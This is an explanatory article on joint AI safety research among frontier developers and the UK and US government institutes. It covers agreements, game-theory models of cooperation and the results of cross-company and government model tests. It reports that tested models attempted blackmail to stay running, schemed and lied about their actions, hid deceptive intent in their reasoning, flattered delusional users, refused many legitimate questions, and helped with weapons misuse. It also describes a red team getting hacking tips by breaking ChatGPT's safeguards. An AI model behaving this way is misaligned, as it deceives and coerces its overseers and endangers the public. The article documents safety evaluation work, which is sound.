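# Joint AI Safety Research by Competing Developers and Government Institutes

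## The participants and the forms their joint work takes

In joint AI safety research, competing developers of advanced AI work with one another or with government institutes, sharing models, data, staff or methods to answer questions about the safety of AI systems. They typically study whether a model (the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT) can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. This work became regular in 2023 and 2024, when the British and American governments set up institutes to study the most capable models and leading companies agreed to give them access. Since then companies have also tested one another's models, and six of them fund safety research and exchange warnings through a common organisation.

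### The companies and their Forum

The companies are frontier developers, firms whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples, and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI are also involved. They sell competing products and guard the details of how they build them, so they need to make arrangements before showing an unreleased model to anyone outside the company.

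Companies coordinate partly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI is not a member. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) that the Forum had set up a private channel for reporting threats and vulnerabilities, allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, and developed practices and standards for managing risk.

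The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations promote the common interests of a trade and are legally allowed to lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not argue for specific policy measures. He did ask for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under competition and export law, which suggests that such requests can be hard to distinguish from policy advocacy.

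### The government institutes

According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, as Araujo, Fort and Guest recount in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Sunak announced the institute in November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in early 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI.

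The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has £360 million in government funding and about 100 staff, some from British intelligence agencies and some from the companies whose models they test. It advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. However, The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies train and build their leading models.

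The American institute began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, following an executive order by President Biden. It was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Writing the next day, Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission.

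In autumn 2026, the federal government began writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) describes. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters used the new name on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre still uses "CAISI" in the headings of its own assessments, and that name is the simpler label for the body at any date since June 2025.

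The two institutes differ more in funding than in mandate. Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding at the American institute in 2024. Its funding was still $10 million a year in 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By then the American centre had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

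### Access by consent

Neither institute is a regulator. Araujo and colleagues identified three functions of the early institutes: doing research on AI safety, helping to develop standards, and connecting governments with industry and with each other. None of these lets an institute require a company to hand over a model, so AISI and CAISI have relied mainly on voluntary agreements for access. These are often memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of what each side intends to do.

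The United States considered a firmer arrangement in 2026 but did not adopt it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not mention CAISI, although CAISI's parent, NIST, has a consulting role.

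The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had still not released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month the administration added an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November his administration had not explained how it would check on them.

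### What counts as joint research

Work with governments or competitors is joint research only when both parties help answer the question and the answer is useful beyond the product being studied. Microsoft's work with CAISI is a clear case on paper. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a plan to develop methods for adversarial assessment, which means probing a system for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways it can fail. Microsoft and NIST are to build frameworks, datasets and workflows together. If the plan works, other testers could use the results on models that Microsoft had no part in.

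Testing done for a developer has a narrower purpose, which is to make that developer's system safer. AISI's red team, a group that simulates attacks, recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team takes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The same exercise can also teach the testers something general, and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. Many pre-deployment tests, in which an outside body examines a model before release, are therefore partly research and partly a service to the developer. When AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the two institutes were doing research together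 while also providing OpenAI with a test of its model.

An independent audit needs an assessor with no obligations to the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving this role to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work. These centres take no money from the developers and have no stake in the result. The same paper criticises the June order for letting the NSA both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models cross it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes close to an independent audit. Z.ai had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, so CAISI could examine it without asking for access. CAISI meets the Federation's condition on money, but its mandate, as given on NIST's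 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", which makes it harder to say that it has no stake in the result.

The EU AI Office evaluates models and talks to the institutes as a peer, but it also regulates the AI market across the European Union, so a company cannot leave the relationship by declining to renew a memorandum. In car safety, the US road safety agency fully combines testing with regulation. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and uses the data to set national standards. AISI and CAISI do part of the equivalent testing and publishing for AI when companies let them, and they can only advise on standards.

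Exchanging warnings is the easiest of the four to mistake for research, because the parties are often the same and the material is technical. Through the Forum's channel, a member can tell the others about a vulnerability, a threat or a worrying capability, under an information-sharing agreement that all six have joined. The company sending a warning passes on what it already knows and doesn't have to run an experiment, though the warning may well prompt a study.

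| Form | Who takes part | What they share | Who controls the result | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research between rivals | Two or more frontier developers | Access to models, test methods | Each company, for its own findings | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025 |
| Joint research with an institute | A developer and a government institute | Datasets, methods, expertise, sometimes models | Both, on the terms they agree | Microsoft and CAISI plan common test frameworks and datasets, 2026 |
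| Testing for a developer | A developer and an outside tester | A model, before or after release | The developer decides what to repair; the tester may publish some findings | AISI attacks ChatGPT's safeguards, 2026 |
| Independent audit | An assessor with no tie to the developer | Access on terms the developer does not set | The assessor | CAISI assesses GLM-5.2, 2026 (a near case) |
| Regulation | A public authority and the firms under its law | Whatever the law demands | The authority | The EU AI Office |
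| Exchange of warnings | Members of a closed group | Threats, vulnerabilities, worrying capabilities | The members, under their agreement | The Frontier Model Forum's private channel |

### The agreements, 2024 to 2026

Access came before most of the paperwork. AISI had begun testing models ahead of release by February 2024, going by the AI Security Institute's own dated list of its work. The main agreements since then are these:

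- **April 2024.** The British and American institutes agree to test advanced models jointly and to share research findings, access to models and staff, as the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* records.
- **29 August 2024.** The US institute signs separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, and joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks.
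- **5 May 2026.** CAISI signs with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* promises evaluations before and after release and "targeted research".
- **5 May 2026.** AISI and Microsoft announce a partnership on evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* adds research on how conversational AI deals with users in sensitive contexts.

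AISI had also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

The two sets of American agreements appear to work in similar ways. The companies give early access, and the government tests and does research with them. The statement MacKenzie reported was therefore right about the work, though Carvao was right about the emphasis. In 2024 NIST wrote of safe and trustworthy AI, and planned to give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with the British institute. In 2026 it wrote of national security and the state of international AI competition, and left out the British institute. It also disclosed that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the new directives, which shows that one administration's memorandum does not bind the next.

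The 2026 announcement gives more detail about practice. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions help evaluators measure what a model knows, because a refusal to answer a question about nerve agents shows little beyond the fact that the refusal training works. A company that supplies them is trusting the government with a more dangerous product than the one it sells. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part.

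Whether that trust proves justified depends on three things. The first is whether cooperation produces safety knowledge that the parties would not have reached as soon by working alone. CAISI's 40 evaluations show that it has been active, but they don't establish this. The second is whose interests the work serves, given that the companies supply the models and can stop supplying them. The third is who learns the results. NIST announced both rounds of agreements without mentioning who may publish the findings, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped making its reports public.

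## Why competitors might gain from shared safety research

Once someone has worked out how to test a model for a dangerous ability, every developer can run the test at little extra cost. The company that paid for the work gets only part of the benefit, because rivals and the public get the rest. Companies acting separately will therefore do less safety research than they would all like, and they could do better by sharing the costs or the results. A government institute can add things that companies lack, such as classified information and knowledge of several companies' models. This argument is plausible, but it applies much better to some kinds of safety work than to others.

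### Who benefits from a safety finding

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that people can use without leaving less for others. Safety findings clearly meet the second condition. For example, an international network of safety institutes used Inspect, AISI's software framework for testing AI models, in a trial mentioned by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), and AISI lost nothing by this. The first condition is more doubtful because a company can keep a finding secret, so safety research can be a public good only if its owner chooses to share it.

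Whoever does safety research bears its costs up front. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this as the usual reason for public research grants and says it applies to AI safety because intangible assets such as algorithms spill over to other firms more often than other assets do. The paper infers from this general economic argument that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, but nobody has measured the shortfall.

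Companies have selfish reasons to make their products safe. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these pressures are weaker in AI than in older industries. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and even its developers find its dangers hard to measure. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders.

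### The collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, then add competition. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, one company may cut its safety testing to move faster. Its rivals then expect to fall behind, so they cut their testing too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each company expects to do better by not cooperating.

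To "cooperate" here means to keep investment in safety at an acceptable level, and to "defect" means to let it drop. Companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else. The argument depends on an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader's research. Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

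Whether a company should cooperate depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the rival cooperates, and d if both defect. Cooperation pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation from this inequality, one for each quantity in it:

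- High trust: the company thinks its rival will probably cooperate (p is high).
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth a lot (a is high).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (b is not too low).
- Low advantage: exploiting a cooperative rival brings little gain (c is low).
- Shared downside: mutual defection is bad for both (d is low).

One argument for joint research is that a shared solution to a safety problem makes it easier to be careful, so a careful company has less to lose if its rival turns out to be careless. Working together also shows each company what the other is doing about safety, which can raise trust.

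### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

How much trust can achieve depends on the payoffs. The table compares two standard games with illustrative payoffs. Each cell lists the company's payoff first and its rival's second.

| Game and company's choice | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
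| Stag hunt: defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The games differ only in the reward for defecting against a cooperator, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more whatever the rival does, so a company should defect even if it is certain its rival will cooperate. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Here a company should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If joint research raised the payoff for cooperating while the rival defects from 0 to 0.5, any chance above one in three would be enough.

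If AI companies are in a stag hunt, they mainly need reassurance, which they can get in part by testing one another's models. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, and someone has to change the payoffs, for instance through fines or liability. Companies might still do joint research in a prisoner's dilemma, but only where it requires them to give up very little.

Askell and colleagues are fairly optimistic that competing companies can cooperate on safety. When companies interact repeatedly, a defector can expect retaliation, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, in which each company does best by cooperating if the others do too. They add that very rapid progress in AI would weaken this incentive, because a company that expected to pull decisively ahead would have less reason to fear retaliation.

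*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI, and the type of game they play depends on the size of the danger. Once the leader's capabilities pass a safety threshold, which rises over time, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt.

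Two of their results are directly relevant to joint research. Faster progress on safety widens the range of conditions in which restraint can last, though it never removes the racing equilibrium. Secrecy narrows that range, because a firm whose new capabilities become visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so has more to gain from abandoning restraint. Access to unreleased models could therefore be valuable even when tests find nothing wrong.

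### A model of research with spillovers

None of this settles whether firms that cooperate would do more research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied that question for ordinary industrial research. Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Firm i does an amount of research x_i, and its cost per unit of output is

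A − x_i − βx_j

where x_j is the rival's research. The spillover β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the rival's research firm i gets for free. Research costs γx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce.

The solution works backwards. Given both research levels, firm i will produce

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

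The factor 2β − 1 gives the net effect of the rival's research on firm i. That research lowers firm i's costs through the spillover, but it also makes the rival a stronger competitor. The benefit outweighs the harm when β is above 0.5.

If each firm then chooses its research to maximise its own profit, it does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If the firms choose research levels together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete for customers, each does

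x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

With a − A = 1, b = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give the following amounts of research per firm. The last column is the amount that would be best for firms and consumers combined.

| Spillover β | Separately | Jointly | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.37 |

Firms that plan research together consider how it affects each other's profits, which a firm acting alone ignores. When spillovers are high (β = 0.8), one firm's research helps its rival, so cooperating firms do more research than they would alone. When spillovers are low (β = 0.2), the research mainly takes business from the rival, so they agree to do less. The switch comes at exactly β = 0.5. Even at high spillovers, cooperation closes only a small part of the gap to the social optimum. The exact share depends on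 the numbers chosen, but the optimum is always above what the firms do.

The spillover, β, also depends partly on the firms. In a 1990 correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that generic research spills over more than applied development, and that firms can raise β by agreeing to share. Common laboratories could bring it to 1. For example, two firms that would each do 0.26 units of research alone at β = 0.2 would each do 0.40 if they set research jointly and shared everything. With these numbers, cooperation increases research as long as sharing raises β above about 0.65.

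### What carries over to AI safety

The model implies that a joint safety programme is a better idea for basic methods, which are useful to every company, than for product features. A method for detecting whether an AI system behaves differently when it is being tested should work on any company's systems, so its β is probably high. A filter tuned to one company's product has a low β, and companies that planned such work together might do less of it than they would as rivals.

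The analogy is loose in several places, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial". Research in their model lowers production costs, so it pays for itself in the market. Safety research often prevents harm to outsiders, which firms don't have to take into account, whether or not they cooperate. Cooperating firms in the model also set their research budgets together, while AI companies mostly exchange access and results. Their closest equivalent to a common budget is the Frontier Model Forum's research money.

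AI companies may suffer from each other's accidents, which strengthens the case for sharing safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe at one lab that destroys the prospects of all labs. In this model, each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. In that situation, a company gains when a rival adopts its safety methods, even if the rival pays nothing and becomes a slightly better competitor.

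Gan's model also shows how much the 1988 model misses by leaving out time. In it, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they take 69 months. The racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. Requiring every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance to about 54%, while the common rule lowers it to about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that more safety research is a weak substitute for going slower. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

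### What partners and public institutes can add

The spillover model treats all research as interchangeable, but a partner may know something a company doesn't. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways collaboration could help. A rival's testers may catch a fault that a company's own staff have learned to overlook. Companies that report accidents and near misses to each other can avoid repeating them, and those that share methods don't have to invent the same one twice. Pooled computing power would let smaller developers run more demanding tests. Felstead also includes agreements to pause development, which competition law may forbid. Felstead gives reasons to expect these benefits but doesn't measure them.

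Government institutes know things that companies usually don't. Testing whether a model can help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon involves information that bears on national security, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. AISI has staff who used to work in intelligence, and CAISI does classified testing, both of which help with such work. An institute that runs the same test on several companies' models can also see whether a weakness is one company's mistake or common to the technology, without the companies having to show each other their unreleased models.

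Askell and colleagues mention punishment as another public contribution. The American nuclear industry runs its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the chemical industry has a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. AISI and CAISI can supply the knowledge and reassurance that help in a stag hunt, but they have no power to impose the penalties needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

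### Safety findings that make models more capable

A company might hesitate to share safety research because some of it also improves products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. Another example is the instruction to "think step by step". Testers use it to find the limits of a model's abilities, and it improved performance on many tasks so much that some developers built it into their systems.

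Bucknall and colleagues propose four questions for governments thinking of working with a rival: whether the work could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They find it relatively safe to cooperate on verification research, such as ways of proving how much computing power a training run used, and on common protocols, such as an agreed definition of an AI incident, which mostly contain what everyone already knows. Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely, since computing clusters can serve any purpose and the best tests of dangerous abilities may reveal how to bring those abilities out.

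The same questions apply to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same courts, so deliberate sabotage is a smaller worry between them than between the United States and China, but commercial advantage is a larger one. Evaluations rank among the riskier things to share, yet they are also what rival companies and institutes most want to work on together. Tests for false or biased answers are easier to share than tests for cyberattack skills, but they do less to address the dangers that led governments to set up the institutes.

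Leaking capability findings would not necessarily speed up the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead. But Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals. A partial leak through a safety project could still help one competitor catch up without removing anyone's reason to race.

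### Free riding and common blind spots

Spillovers make safety research worth pooling, but they also give companies a reason to let others pay for it. In the 1988 model, a firm acting alone does less research as the spillover β rises, falling from 0.26 at β = 0.2 to 0.18 at β = 0.8. A joint programme solves this problem only for its members. xAI, for example, is outside the Frontier Model Forum and could use anything the members publish without contributing.

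Members of a joint research venture could keep their findings to themselves, but then outsiders' models would stay more dangerous, which might harm the members too. Public money avoids this dilemma, and that is a good argument for funding institutes like AISI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests another option. If the law required AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, every company would in effect have to join a common safety research venture.

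Pooling could also go too far. Duplicated research, which economists often count as waste, can be useful in safety because a second test can catch what the first one missed. Suppose two companies have different tests, each of which misses one dangerous behaviour in five. If their errors are unrelated, the two tests together miss only one in 25. If both companies adopt the same test, they miss one in five, and may be falsely reassured because their results agree.

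Some evidence suggests that shared measures can mislead. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports experiments with dozens of models in which many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, correlated highly with general capability. A company can therefore score better on such a benchmark by building a more capable model. If the whole industry relied on that benchmark, every company could report progress on safety without having made any. Askell and colleagues' suggestion that companies coordinate on particular benchmarks thus looks risky, at least until someone checks what those benchmarks measure.

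Companies can reduce the problem by sharing access and results while keeping their own methods. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* extends the spillover model to firms that do joint and separate research at the same time. The two strengthen each other, because what partners share also helps each of them in its own work. With two firms, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share rises with spillovers. Cross-testing, in which each company applies its own tests to the other's models, fits this pattern better than a single common test.

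### Whether competition makes AI safer

Some people think competition itself makes AI safer. The European Union's top competition official appears to be one of them, judging by the *Law360* headline "EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk". If customers can tell which products are safe, companies will compete to supply them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues instead that competition undermines investment in safety when speed brings a decisive advantage. Its examples are recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which spread widely in a competitive market.

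*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how both views can be right about different companies. In its model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice loses the agency money and damages its reputation, so the agencies pay for extra safety training. They invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider may invest too little, because it can't recover the full value of its safety work through its fees.

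The 1988 model helps explain the agencies' behaviour. Each agency's training improves only its own chatbot, so there is no spillover and rivalry pushes investment up. The provider, whose training benefits every agency, underinvests. Frontier developers are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, for which customers can't wait to see whose product fails first.

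## What joint projects have done and found

Frontier developers and government institutes have published enough joint work to compare the case for cooperation with its results. The best documented projects are OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, government testing of unreleased models and safeguards, and a few research papers. These projects revealed faults, and the companies fixed many of them. It is much harder to tell whether the faults would have been found as soon without cooperation.

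### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and for comparison ran the same tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the four OpenAI models that Anthropic tested. All of these models except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

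Both companies relaxed some protections outside the models that would have interrupted the tests, but left the models' safety training in place. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, an interface for outside programmers.

OpenAI tested whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's, whether they resist jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), how often they make things up, and whether they scheme, for example by lying about what they have done. Anthropic tested for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation and sabotage. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations, researchers built some scenarios by hand, and an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended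 probes of about 100 turns each on every model.

Anthropic's most worrying results concerned misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks much more readily than o3 or the Claude models, often after little persuasion. Claude Opus 4 was more resistant than those three but sometimes complied, while Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

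o4-mini did better in OpenAI's jailbreak tests than in Anthropic's misuse tests. OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, disguised each in about 20 ways, and scored each model on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. o4-mini and the other reasoning models mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to fool. VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks. But in Anthropic's tests, o4-mini often helped with misuse without a jailbreak, and permissive background instructions could be enough. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would probably have thought o4-mini safer than it was.

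The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak test, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. It tended to mark a model down for declining tactfully or changing the subject instead of refusing bluntly, and it made this mistake more often with the Claude models. A company that grades a rival's model can easily mistake an unfamiliar style for a safety fault unless someone reads the transcripts.

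OpenAI tested the factual accuracy of both companies' models by asking about real people and setting short factual questions, with web browsing switched off. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more up. On the short questions, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 and both Claude models, so they differed mainly in how often they guessed.

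Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer. One that refuses 70 questions out of 100 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while one that answers everything gives 50 of each. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and got only a quarter of the remaining music questions right, so refusing is not always a sign of good judgement.

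Every model was sometimes sycophantic. Some endorsed the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid, usually after some initial resistance. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. OpenAI tested the models for scheming in 13 scenarios that it had developed with the testing organisation Apollo Research, running each one 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. Anthropic found that every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if a scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive.

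### What the exchange added

OpenAI's account of what it learned only modestly supports the idea that a rival's testers catch what a company's own staff overlook. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, such as sycophancy and help with disallowed requests, and it didn't name a fault that its own tests had missed. Anthropic did widen the range of situations tested, with tests for whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour and "Spirituality & Gratitude", which OpenAI did not prioritise internally.

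In its tests of Claude models, OpenAI singled out the high refusal rate as an issue for future versions. It also found that o3 usually stated in its reasoning that it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided such language while doing the same thing. This difference matters for detecting deception by reading a model's reasoning, and it is easier to notice when the same tester sees both companies' models.

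The rankings deserve little weight. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. Its test of conflicting instructions reused prompts that had already worked on its models, so Claude's good result on that test was to be expected. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score most of its results, which could also introduce bias, and its testing software was poorly suited to OpenAI's reasoning models. Both companies put models in artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and neither claimed to measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

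A more basic limit is that both companies tested only released models. Such an exchange can influence the next model, but it comes too late to prevent the tested model's release or change it beforehand. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the results came out, and said the new model improved on several of the weaknesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic called their exchange a pilot, and they came close to a second round. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported this, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that article, gives the terms the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. Under a binding agreement, each company would get API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data.

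The companies then dropped the plan for reasons that are not public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, an investment writer, speculates that a tester could use the answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper copy of it, and that a rival's written warning could count against a company in court if it released the model anyway. Both worries would apply even to terms as limited as these.

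Some cooperation has continued. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes this as work on "steps" to address safety issues, which could mean anything from shared tests to a common statement.

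### The joint government test of o1

Government institutes can test models before the public gets them. The American and British institutes did this with OpenAI's o1, and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release on 5 December 2024. NIST published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, 13 days after the release. The model is long out of date, but few joint government tests have produced such detailed public results.

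The two institutes ran separate tests in three areas: cyberattack skills, biology, and software and AI development. They asked the model questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, and had scientists watch it work. Specialists from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency helped the American team with the cyberattack tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The institutes compared the model with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

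| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

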